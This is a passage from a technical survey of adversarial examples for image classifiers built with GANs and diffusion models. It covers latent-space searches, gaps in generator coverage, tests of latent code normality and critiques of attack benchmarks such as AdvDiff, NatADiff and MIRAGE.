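It also matters which images people check. *DILLEMA* (2025) edits existing images with the help of language and diffusion models, and assessors found that only 1 of 300 edited ImageNet images had lost its label. The 300 were a random sample of everything the method had generated, whereas the studies above checked only misclassified images. The share of images that keep their class can differ greatly between these two kinds of sample. Suppose that 1% of edited images change class and the classifier correctly gives all of these their new class, while it mislabels 1% of the rest. Then 99% of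 all the images have kept their class, but about half of the apparent errors are false. A check meant to support an error count therefore has to sample from the apparent errors.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A model that takes images and text could replace the workers for much less money. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a full human study of one attack costs about £215, against at most about $5 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They had GPT-4o rate how altered each image looked. It recognised about 96% of the unaltered images as real. For four of the attacks, it recognised between 89% and 95% of the altered images as altered. For the other two, both based on diffusion models, it recognised 61% and 29%. It did worst on the attack whose images people had also rated as the most real.

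Rating realism is a different task from naming a class, and a newer model might do better at both. But a model that labels images can make the same errors as the target, just as an auxiliary classifier can. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images to fool publicly available CLIP models, and the same images reliably misled commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If such a system mislabels a valid adversarial example as the target does, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the image has changed class and discard a real error.

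## Tests of the generative model itself

People can confirm that a generated image still shows a 5, but not that it could have come from the data distribution. A latent search relies on the assumption that the generator's range, the set of all images it can produce, matches that distribution. The range may include images that would never occur in the data and leave out some that do.

These two failures bias in-distribution robustness in opposite directions. Because $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a minimum over generated images, extra images can only reduce it and missing images can only increase it. A generator with both failures could give roughly the right value by accident.

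### Images the data would never contain

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, searched for codes that make a GAN produce something foreign to its training data. They took a target image $t$ from another dataset and used gradient descent on the code to minimise

$$d(t, g(z)) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \left(\mu_i - \tilde{\mu}_i(z)\right)^2.$$

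Here $d$ is the difference between the images, $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th moment of the prior (the mean of the $i$-th powers), and $\tilde{\mu}_i(z)$ is the same moment computed from the numbers in the code $z$. The second term keeps those numbers looking like random draws from the prior. With a Gaussian prior, the search matched four moments.

A GAN trained only on CelebA faces could be steered in this way to generate a handwritten digit. To test this systematically, Pasquini and colleagues trained smaller GANs on CIFAR-10, on SVHN house numbers and on ColorMNIST, which is MNIST with coloured backgrounds. The 128 targets were handwritten characters, faces, shoes and photographs of objects that CIFAR-10 lacks. The table shows their results for Gaussian codes, converted to a typical pixel error as a percentage of the pixel range.

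| Generator | Training data | 100 latent numbers | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary | SVHN | 13.6% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Ordinary | ColorMNIST | 25.1% | 23.0% | 20.9% |
| Class-conditional | CIFAR-10 | 15.3% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Class-conditional | SVHN | 16.3% | 13.0% | 12.8% |

The CIFAR-10 generators reproduced the foreign images well, and a longer latent code improved the results. The ColorMNIST generators failed, which Pasquini and colleagues attribute to less varied training data. The class-conditional generators were auxiliary classifier GANs, the type that Song and colleagues searched. For these, the requested class made no noticeable difference to how well the search could reproduce a target.

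All 128 Gaussian codes passed a standard test of normality at the 5% level. This is weaker evidence of normality than it seems, because the search explicitly matched the moments on which such tests largely depend. About 5% of genuine Gaussian codes should fail, so the chance that all 128 would pass is about 0.1%, which suggests that the codes as a group are more regular than genuine Gaussian samples.

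The experiment also doesn't measure how often random sampling would produce a foreign image. All codes of the same length have the same density, so the frequency depends on what share of the latent space produces such images, which could be tiny. A gradient search can reach regions that random sampling practically never does, as it did on the concentric spheres. But an attack on a classifier isn't aiming for a foreign image, and it often stays close to a valid starting code. The experiment therefore proves that codes for foreign images exist, but it doesn't show how often an attack would find them. Pasquini and colleagues also found that some ResNet-based GANs resisted the search even when trained on CIFAR-10.

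In *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models* (2021), a GAN trained on images containing rectangles produced some images without any, possibly because its discriminator had not learned to reject such images.

### Holes in generative defences

*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) reports a related weakness in classifiers that use a generator as a defence. DefenseGAN replaces each input with the closest image its generator can produce and classifies that image. Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) trains one variational autoencoder per class and chooses the class whose autoencoder reconstructs the input best. If generators produced only plausible images, these defences would remove any perturbation that moved the input outside the data distribution.

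Both defences must search for a code before they classify an input, which makes it hard to compute a gradient for an attack. Chen and colleagues let the search finish, move its result back by five gradient steps, and then retrace those steps forwards. They backpropagate through this short path to approximate how the recovered code changes with the input.

The tests of the attack used 3s against 5s from MNIST and aeroplanes against horses from CIFAR-10. With 32 latent dimensions, the attack on digits needed an average perturbation of 5.57 for DefenseGAN and 3.90 for ABS. An earlier attack needed 7.13 and 5.34, respectively. A perturbation of 5.57 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 9% of its range.

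Chen and colleagues found that many of the images DefenseGAN substituted for attacked inputs were ambiguous shapes that belonged to neither class. They call the codes that produce such images "holes" in the latent space. ABS failed differently, when an autoencoder trained on one digit could also reconstruct the other. It could not do this well with 8 latent numbers but could with 32, and the perturbation needed to fool ABS fell from 4.85 to 3.90. This undermines the assumption of Stutz and colleagues that a decoder trained only on 5s produces only 5s. Their codes have 10 numbers, which is closer to the safer setting of 8, although their decoders and data differ.

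Penalising improbable codes did not solve the problem. For DefenseGAN, Chen and colleagues penalised codes whose numbers did not look like Gaussian draws, but the generator still produced images outside the data. For ABS, they penalised codes whose density fell below a threshold set from the training images, but robustness did not improve significantly. They conclude that holes are everywhere in these latent spaces and hard to detect. They show examples of bad images but don't count them, so the evidence that holes are everywhere is thin.

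### The length of a Gaussian code

The lengths of Gaussian codes explain why the zero vector, the code with the highest density, is not a typical one. The squared length of a standard Gaussian code is a sum of $d$ squared numbers, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2 = d, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|z\|^2 = 2d.$$

A code's length is therefore close to $\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large $d$ is. In 100 dimensions, almost all codes have lengths between 8 and 12.

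The density falls with length as $e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$. But there is very little room near zero, because the volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{d-1}$. The probability of drawing a code of length $r$ is therefore proportional to

$$r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $\sqrt{d-1}$. In 100 dimensions, a code of length 5 has about $2 \times 10^{16}$ times the density of a code of length 10. Its shell has about $6 \times 10^{29}$ times less room, though, so lengths near 5 turn up about $3 \times 10^{13}$ times less often.

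A limit on each coordinate doesn't fix this. Stutz and colleagues restrict each of ten latent numbers to between −2 and 2. A corner of the resulting box has a length of 6.3, twice the typical length, and fewer than 2 random codes in 100,000 are that long. In 100 dimensions, the same limits would allow both the zero vector and corners of length 20, yet exclude about 99% of random codes. Codes that are too long tend to produce GAN images with oversaturated colours because they push the generator's last layer to its limits, as *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) explains.

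A latent code needs a typical length to produce a realistic image, but a typical length is not enough. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (Bodin, Stere and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on a code that had exactly the most likely length but in which every number was the same. Neither version produced a realistic image. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (Li, 2021) reported unrealistic faces from codes of suitable length whose values were skewed, had heavy tails or formed a visible pattern. Correcting these defects made the faces realistic again.

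Bodin and colleagues compared ways of catching such codes, using nine kinds that made Stable Diffusion fail. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a code's values with a Gaussian, and the similar Cramér–von Mises test both separated all nine from genuine codes. Density did not, and was sometimes far higher for the failures than for genuine codes. Length caught only a few. The Shapiro–Wilk test, another common choice, missed several of the failures, perhaps because it suits smaller samples than the tens of thousands of values in these codes.

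Even the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not depend on the order of the values in a code. Sorting a genuine code from smallest to largest leaves the test result unchanged but creates the kind of pattern that spoiled Li's faces. A study therefore needs a separate test for patterns among neighbouring values.

### Images the generator leaves out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for objects missing from GAN images of bedrooms and churches. A segmentation network assigned every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. They then compared the area that each kind of object occupied. If $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and covariance of these areas in the training images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those in the generated ones, the overall difference is

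$$\mathrm{FSD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right).$$

For bedrooms this distance was 428.4 for a Wasserstein GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The newer models were much better, but even StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN's churches had too few people, cars and fences. It usually left these objects out rather than drawing them badly, and the scene looked complete without them.

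Neither a person judging generated images one at a time nor a latent search can detect such gaps. If a classifier mislabels churches whenever a crowd stands in front, searching the latent space of a generator that leaves out crowds will never find the error.

*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports recall and coverage for newer generators on ImageNet. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. Both measure closeness using a trained network's features, not pixels.

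| Generator | Type | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.89 |

BigGAN has the lowest score on both measures. Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate robustness on ten ImageNet classes, and Reznik and colleagues searched its latent space. By the recall measure, more than half of real ImageNet images lie outside the region that BigGAN's samples occupy. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between robust classifiers and the theoretical ceiling on BigGAN's images, so it may not hold for real photographs.

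Recall and coverage rank some of the other generators differently. RQ-Transformer has slightly higher recall than StyleGAN-XL but much lower coverage. *CADMA* (2026) criticises using a single recall score because it can be high even when a generator covers the data poorly. A single score also can't distinguish a generator that omits part of the data from one that produces too many similar images. The first kind has no adversarial examples to find in the omitted part, while the second may have some, but random sampling would find them slowly.

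*Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (2024) found that even the best ImageNet generator had properly learned only 77% of the data, however many images it produced. The measure is based on the number of distinct real images retrieved as the closest matches to generated ones. Each generator produced equal numbers of images for every class, so the missing variety was within classes. An in-distribution search explores this within-class variety, since it tries to change an image without changing its class.

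### What a reconstruction loses

When a search starts from the reconstruction of a real photograph, anything the generator can't reproduce is lost before the first step. Suppose the reconstruction is 5 units from the photograph, and the search moves the image by 1 unit. The adversarial image is between 4 and 6 units from the photograph, but a study that measures from the reconstruction would report a distance of only 1 unit.

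A poor reconstruction may be caused by the generator or by the inverter. Bau and colleagues separated the two by testing their inverter on images that the GAN had generated, since each of these has a latent code that reproduces it exactly. The inverter reconstructed them almost perfectly. So when it reconstructed a photograph of people outside a church without the people, the generator was probably the cause.

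They inverted only the generator's later layers, because a search through all 15 layers of Progressive GAN quickly got stuck. The later layers can produce everything the full generator can, and more, so if they cannot draw an object, the full generator cannot either. The search could still miss an object that the later layers can draw, especially because it penalised large departures from what the early layers normally produce.

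More flexible codes reduce reconstruction error. Li found that a single StyleGAN2 code was generally not enough to reconstruct an image, and instead fed 14 separate codes into different layers. But more flexible codes also make it easier to produce images outside the data, so a generator may reconstruct a photograph perfectly because it can reconstruct almost anything. Longer codes improved the foreign images that Pasquini and colleagues generated, and let the ABS autoencoder for one digit produce a different digit.

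With a diffusion model, one can instead find a code by running the denoising process backwards from the photograph. Bodin and colleagues did this for 200 ImageNet photographs, using various numbers of steps. With few steps, the reconstructions were poor and the codes were far from Gaussian. More steps generally improved both, but many codes that gave accurate reconstructions still failed the normality test.

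A code can reconstruct a photograph accurately and still be a poor starting point for a latent search. Taking one backward step and then one forward step returns the original photograph exactly, but a code halfway between two codes made this way produces the two photographs laid over each other. A search from a one-step code would therefore move through blends of photographs rather than realistic alternatives. Bodin and colleagues avoided many of the poor images that appeared between codes by requiring both an accurate reconstruction and a plausible normality score.

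### Searches that target the generator

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) uses latent search to test the generator itself. Its method, SAGE, gives a text-to-image model a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and searches for a starting latent code that makes the model produce an image without a cat. Image classifiers detect the failure, and three people then check each image.

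The search adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a random code, with each coordinate limited to between −1 and 1. To keep the gradient from vanishing, SAGE temporarily gives $\delta$ a shortcut into an intermediate denoising step:

$$z_t^{*} = 0.9\, z_t + 0.1\, \delta.$$

After the search, Liu and colleagues removed the shortcut and generated the final image normally. They compared SAGE with ordinary PGD on the code.

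| Generator | Search | Classifiers found a failure | People confirmed it | Codes flagged as non-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PGD | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd | PGD | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 100% | 85.0% | 7.4% |

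The images that people rejected are the ones researchers look for when searching for classifier errors, because the cat is there and the classifiers miss it. Whether the generator or the classifiers are at fault depends heavily on which classifiers the search uses. People confirmed 77.5% of the failures as the generator's when Liu and colleagues included a classifier trained on outlines, but only 32.5% when Liu and colleagues left it out. The choice of classifier may matter in the same way when researchers use latent searches to compare classifiers. A more robust classifier may have a larger share of apparent errors that are really the generator's, so counting them all would make good classifiers look worse than they are.

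Liu and colleagues used SAGE to find two kinds of failure in the latent space: distorted images, and natural-looking scenes without the requested object. They report that the distorted images come from connected regions, not isolated points, and that random sampling can produce them too. In five categories that they had identified with SAGE as weak, randomly sampled images lacked the requested object 2.7% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% for version 1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE.

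The low rates of non-Gaussian codes are less reassuring. Liu and colleagues relied on the Shapiro–Wilk test, which passed several of the bad codes that Bodin and colleagues tried, and on limits for the mean and variance. They allowed a mean of up to 0.05. Bodin and colleagues give 36,864 latent numbers for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and for a code of that size, 0.05 is nearly ten times the standard deviation of the mean expected by chance.

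Much of the later work looks for prompts or concepts that generators handle badly, rather than bad latent codes. *FailureAtlas* (2025) explores and maps these failures automatically, and *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses automated prompt search to look for social biases. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for concepts that generators miss. *FineGRAIN* (2025) uses 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure, with human labels for the images from five models.

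Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, note that errors in combining objects and attributes have persisted across generations of models, even though individual objects look crisp. They propose a training method to reduce these errors. Because of such errors, a realistic image can fail to match its intended label, and no test of realism would catch the mismatch.

The attack in *Adversarial examples for generative models* changes an encoder's input rather than a generator's code. In its main scenario, a sender compresses what looks like a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into a different picture chosen by the attacker. An encoder can thus return a badly wrong code for an ordinary-looking image, so latent searches that use an encoder need to check its reconstructions.

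### Checks that a study could report

The checks that need the least computation are those on the latent code. A study could report the code's length and the results of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a test for patterns, comparing each with the results for random codes. Likelihood is useful only with such a comparison, because a value far above the usual range is as suspicious as one far below it. If the search optimised a quantity, as Pasquini and colleagues did with the moments, a good score on that quantity is not independent evidence.

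An adversarial image can be tested by measuring its distance to the nearest training image and comparing that with the same distance for held-out photographs. If the adversarial image is much further away, it is probably out of distribution. The distance should be measured with a network other than the classifier under attack, because the classifier may misplace the image for the same reason that it mislabels it. A short distance doesn't prove that the image is in-distribution, because a small artifact, like those Buzhinsky and colleagues saw on faces, may barely change the distance.

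Reconstruction error is most informative for three sets of images. The error on generated images shows how well the inverter works, and the error on held-out photographs shows what the generator leaves out. The error on images from an unrelated dataset shows whether the generator is so flexible that a good reconstruction means little. Recall and coverage for each class would also show where a failed search is only weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist.

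Human checks should include random outputs as well as adversarial ones. If people find that 3% of random images lack the requested object, and a search reports errors on 4% of images, few of those errors can be attributed to the classifier. Sampling latent codes near each adversarial one would show whether the error occurs throughout a region that ordinary generation might reach or only at an isolated point.

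A second generator, preferably of a different type, can test whether a result depends on quirks of the first. Researchers can rerun the search with the second generator to see whether the classifiers keep the same ranking. They can also check whether it can reproduce the adversarial image from a typical latent code. Success is good evidence that the image is in-distribution only if the generator can't also reproduce images from outside the training distribution, and failure may mean only that the inverter got stuck before finding a suitable code. Two generators trained on the same photographs may also miss the same kinds of images, so their agreement is better evidence that an image is plausible than that they cover the whole distribution.

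## Attack benchmarks that use diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image over tens or hundreds of steps, so an attack can change the noise at the start, the compressed image at the end, or every step in between. This choice affects how likely the result is to be in-distribution. Most papers on these attacks are benchmarks, which rank methods by how often they fool a classifier and how realistic their images look.

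### Two latent spaces

Training mixes images with Gaussian noise. If $x_0$ is an image and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the mixture at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. A network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. DDIM, a common sampler, adds no fresh noise on the way, so the starting noise alone determines the image. The starting noise is therefore a latent code in the usual sense, with a standard Gaussian prior.

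Stable Diffusion runs this process on compressed images instead of pixels. Its autoencoder reduces a 512 by 512 pixel colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The sampler turns noise of that smaller size into a compressed image, which the decoder turns into pixels. An attack can search either the starting noise or the compressed image.

The compressed image has no simple prior, so the system needs a diffusion model to represent the distribution of compressed photographs. The autoencoder also has codes for unrealistic images.

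An example with one-number "images" shows the difference. Suppose that half of all natural images lie close to 1 and half close to −1, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. A perfect autoencoder can use the number itself as its code, so a search that shifts the code from 1 to 0.5 produces the output 0.5, which is five standard deviations from the nearest group of natural images. In one dimension, an ideal DDIM sampler maps each percentile of the noise to the same percentile of the data, so the image 1 comes from the noise value 0.674. As a search lowers this value, the output stays near 1 until the noise is almost zero, then jumps to about −1. Only noise values within 0.0000004 of zero give an output between −0.5 and 0.5. A gradient search could target that range, but random noise falls in it only about 3 times in 10 million.

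### Searching the compressed image

*Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023) ran gradient ascent on Stable Diffusion's latent codes, with no denoising. The changes followed the content of the picture instead of covering it with noise. In one example, a cat lost its mouth and gained an odd paw but still looked like a cat. Zheng found that the usual limits on pixel changes are poorly suited to such edits, because an almost invisible edit can change a few pixels by a large amount.

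*Latent Transfer Attack*, from March 2026, adds a soft limit on pixel changes. It encodes a photograph $x$ and searches for the code $z$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(\mathrm{dec}(z))), y)\right] - \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(|\mathrm{dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\ 0\right).$$

Here $t$ is a random resize and crop, $n$ is the number of pixel values and $\epsilon$ is 16/255. The second term penalises only the part of each pixel change that exceeds $\epsilon$. The method also slightly blurs the change to the code every ten steps.

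The main test measured transfer, or whether images made with one classifier's gradients also fool other classifiers. The average success rate over nine ImageNet classifiers, including the one whose gradients were used, was 89.9% for images made with ResNet-50, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 98.4% with VGG-16. These averages are higher than those of all seven attacks in the comparison.

However, the attack moved the images out of the distribution. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the averages and covariances of two sets of images' features from Inception, an image classifier, using the same formula that Bau and colleagues applied to object areas. A lower FID means that these statistics are more similar. Encoding and decoding the photographs without an attack gave an FID of 34.6, and the attack raised it to 96.9. Eight participants also judged whether images were original or modified,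 and they called 91.5% of the clean photographs original but only 19.0% of the attacked ones.

The soft limit did little to prevent this. The published signal-to-noise ratio for the ResNet-50 images, 22.3 decibels, corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 20/255, which is impossible if every change stays within 16/255. Encoding and decoding alone produce an error of about 13/255. The success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as the limit varied from 4/255 to 32/255. Leaving out the blurring had a larger effect, raising the success rate to 98.2% and the FID to 128.0.

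The attack also survives DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. With ResNet-50 as the source, 63.9% of the attacked images still succeeded afterwards, compared with at most 35.5% for the other attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* attributes this to perturbations that follow the structure of the image. That may be right, but the result is weak evidence that the images are in-distribution, since broad changes can survive noise that wipes out fine ones.

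### Re-rendering road scenes

An attack that searches the starting noise of a real photograph must first recover that noise by running the sampler backwards, which often works poorly, and then pass each gradient through every denoising step. A common compromise is to run the sampler only partway back. DiffAttack (2023), which many benchmarks use for comparison, partly inverts a photograph, changes the result and denoises it. Even a few denoising steps can alter the content. When Zheng ran DiffAttack with its default settings, it replaced a vegetable in the middle of the picture and removed a watermark.

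Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, applied partial denoising to road scenes. Their method, MIRAGE, targets MapTR, a model that draws a map of lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings from six camera images. The generator is MagicDrive, which is based on Stable Diffusion and takes a road layout as an extra input. MIRAGE encodes each camera image as $z_0$, adds a bounded change $\delta$ and mixes in noise:

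$$z_{\mathrm{noisy}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,(z_0 + \delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\varepsilon.$$

It then runs the last 6 of 20 denoising steps and decodes the result. Wang and colleagues call the encoding "inversion", but they don't run the sampler backwards. The noise $\varepsilon$ stays fixed so that every PGD step optimizes the same objective. The gradient passes through all six denoising steps, and the program saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. A further loss term, based on CLIP, steers the changes towards shadows or wet road surfaces.

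The six steps should correct some of the unrealistic detail that plain decoding would keep. But much of the coarse structure of $z_0 + \delta$ remains, so an improbable change can persist.

On 100 scenes, Wang and colleagues reduced the average number of detected boundaries from 8.14 to 3.44, a fall of 57.7%. Ordinary PGD on pixels reduced it by 72.0%. In a second test, they tried to make MapTR detect boundaries that didn't exist. MIRAGE added 1.88 detections per scene on average, while the pixel attack lowered the count. The images from the first test also changed the route chosen by VAD, a separate driving model, by an average of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.46 for the pixel attack.

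Some of these lost detections may come from re-rendering the scene, not from the search. In a test on three scenes, the smallest change to the code already removed 45.5% of detections. That test had no run with $\delta = 0$, which would have shown how many detections disappear from re-rendering alone.

Some of the missing boundaries may not be errors either. The road layout given to MagicDrive makes it more likely to keep each boundary visible, but if a boundary fades from the image, MapTR is right not to report it. Wang and colleagues had two vision-language models judge whether the images looked realistic, but did not ask them whether the boundaries were still there. The models judged 79.9% and 84.4% of the MIRAGE images realistic, against 96.5% and 98.5% of clean ones. They also agreed little beyond chance on individual images, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement.

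Wang and colleagues found that MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unmodified samples, though most of these misses were minor. Ordinary test data therefore already show that this model makes in-distribution errors.

### Guiding every step

Guidance avoids the long backward pass by adding a classifier's gradient during generation. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, request an image of class $y$ and let the sampler produce $x_{t-1}$ as usual. They then move it towards a wrong class $y_a$:

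$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}).$$

Here $p_f$ is the target classifier's confidence, $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random noise at this step and $s$ sets the strength.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. The probability of $x_{t-1}$, given that the classifier will label the finished image $y_a$, is proportional to

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; p(y_a \mid x_{t-1}).$$

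The first factor is Gaussian. If the logarithm of the second is roughly linear nearby, multiplying the two just moves the Gaussian's mean by $\sigma_t^2$ times that logarithm's gradient. With exact probabilities and $s = 1$, this would be an ideal search, drawing from the generator's own distribution restricted to images that the classifier labels $y_a$.

AdvDiff departs from this ideal by tuning $s$ and by applying an ordinary classifier to the partly denoised image. The second factor should be the probability that the classifier will assign $y_a$ to the finished image. The classifier was not trained on noisy images, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that guidance has little effect in the early steps for this reason.

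In its second form of guidance, AdvDiff adds the gradient at the finished image to the starting noise after each complete run, then generates again. Like the method of Seo and colleagues, this skips the sampler's Jacobian.

Dai and colleagues argue that diffusion models suit attacks better than GANs do. A GAN trains only on codes from its prior, so a code moved by a gradient is unlike those it trained on, and a small shift can change the whole image. But guidance also moves a diffusion model's input away from the ordinary mixtures of images and noise it trained on. The better argument for diffusion models is that guidance makes many small changes, and later steps can correct some of the damage.

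On ImageNet, AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 with 99.8% of its images, and the FID rose from 12.3 without an attack to 16.2. The BigGAN version of the search by Song, Kushman and colleagues raised the FID from 19.3 to 25.4. In a small test on MNIST, 20 participants each checked whether 50 digits from each method had changed class. They flagged 102 of 1,000 cases for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for the GAN search.

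Transfer was weak, with success rates of 20.5% on ResNet-152, 14.9% on Inception-v3 and 17.8% on ViT-B, a transformer. An untargeted version, which lowers confidence in the right class instead of raising confidence in a chosen wrong class, reached 52.0%, 42.7% and 36.0% on the same models, but its FID was 22.8.

### Guiding towards two classes

In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) explain why guidance may end up producing ordinary adversarial examples. The diffusion model pulls the image towards natural ones, while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest region with the wrong label. For a classifier without adversarial training, such regions are very close to almost any natural image, so an invisible perturbation is enough to reach one without making the image look unnatural. When Collins and colleagues generated images from the same noise with and without AdvDiff's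 guidance, the two were nearly identical. Dai and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.03, where 0 means identical, which fits this explanation.

AdvDiff's 99.8% may therefore come mostly from generated images with a small off-distribution perturbation. If so, it is better evidence about unconstrained robustness $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$ than about in-distribution robustness $r_{\mathrm{in}}$.

NatADiff tries to prevent this in two ways. At each guided step it estimates the finished image from the current noisy one:

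$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the predicted noise. It shows the classifier several transformed copies of this estimate and averages the scores, because a fine-tuned perturbation rarely survives cropping and rotation. The gradient passes through only one denoising step at a time, but generating an image still takes about 103 seconds.

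The second change is to steer the generator itself towards images with features of both classes. Collins and colleagues start from the observation that classifiers often rely on context, such as the sea for a shark, and that photographs they get wrong often contain features of the wrong class. Let $v_y$ be the difference that a prompt for class $y$ makes to the predicted noise, and $v_{y \cap \tilde y}$ the difference that a prompt naming both classes makes. NatADiff uses

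$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon(x_t) + \omega(1-\mu)\,v_y + \mu\rho\, v_{y \cap \tilde y},$$

where $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the prompts and $\mu$ shifts the emphasis from one class to both. If the finished image doesn't fool the classifier, the procedure raises $\mu$ and the classifier's guidance and tries again.

The table gives success rates for attacks that used ResNet-50's gradients. The transfer column is the average success rate over the eight other classifiers. "Random" means the wrong class was chosen at random, and "similar" means it was close in meaning to the right one. The last column gives FID against ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong.

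| Images | ResNet-50 | Transfer | FID, ordinary photographs | FID, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, random | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, similar | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
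| NatADiff, similar | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff's errors transfer much better, which suggests that they depend less on the quirks of one classifier. Collins and colleagues also conclude that its images resemble natural errors more closely than images made with AdvDiff's guidance. The FID against ImageNet-A supports this conclusion when the target is random, but NatADiff's FID is slightly worse than AdvDiff's when the target is similar.

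The comparison lacks a baseline for the transfer rates of AdvDiff and NatADiff. Its clean images are photographs, but these two methods create new images from a prompt, and classifiers may mislabel many of them without any attack. For example, ImageNet has two classes named "crane", a bird and a machine, so a prompt with only the class name could produce the wrong one. With AdvDiff's guidance and random targets, average transfer was 31.4% from ResNet-50, 34.5% from Inception-v3 and 34.2% from ViT-H, a large transformer. These similar rates suggest that classifiers would mislabel about a third of the images whichever classifier guided them. In a test of 50 NatADiff images made with very weak guidance from ResNet-50, ResNet-50 mislabelled 38% and the other classifiers mislabelled 33% on average.

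An attack can also score well while producing invalid images. Raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 increased NatADiff's average success rate over all nine classifiers from 52.1% to 69.5% and improved its FID from 67.7 to 61.7. But at high values of $\mu$, some images contained objects of both classes, and others showed only the wrong class, so the classifier was right. Collins and colleagues chose $\mu = 0.2$ after inspecting images by hand. In their main comparison of attacks, NatADiff had the highest average success rate, 73.2%, when it attacked ViT-H with random targets. Those images had visible artifacts and an FID of 88.0, and Collins and colleagues say the artifacts inflated the success rate.

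### Searching over editing instructions

A search can also change the text that controls the generator instead of the latent codes. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses this approach to edit existing photographs. A language model writes an instruction to change the background, the weather or the material and colour of an object, and an image editor carries it out. The search scores the result by the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong class minus its confidence in the right one. It then returns the scores to the language model, which generates variations on the best instruction. The search also combines instructions, keeping a combination only if it improves the score.

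When the classifier mislabels an edited image, the language model compares it with the original to check whether the main object is unchanged and the edit is plausible. If it rejects the image, the search continues. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the instructions named another ImageNet class, and in those cases Song and colleagues don't count a prediction of the named class as a success.

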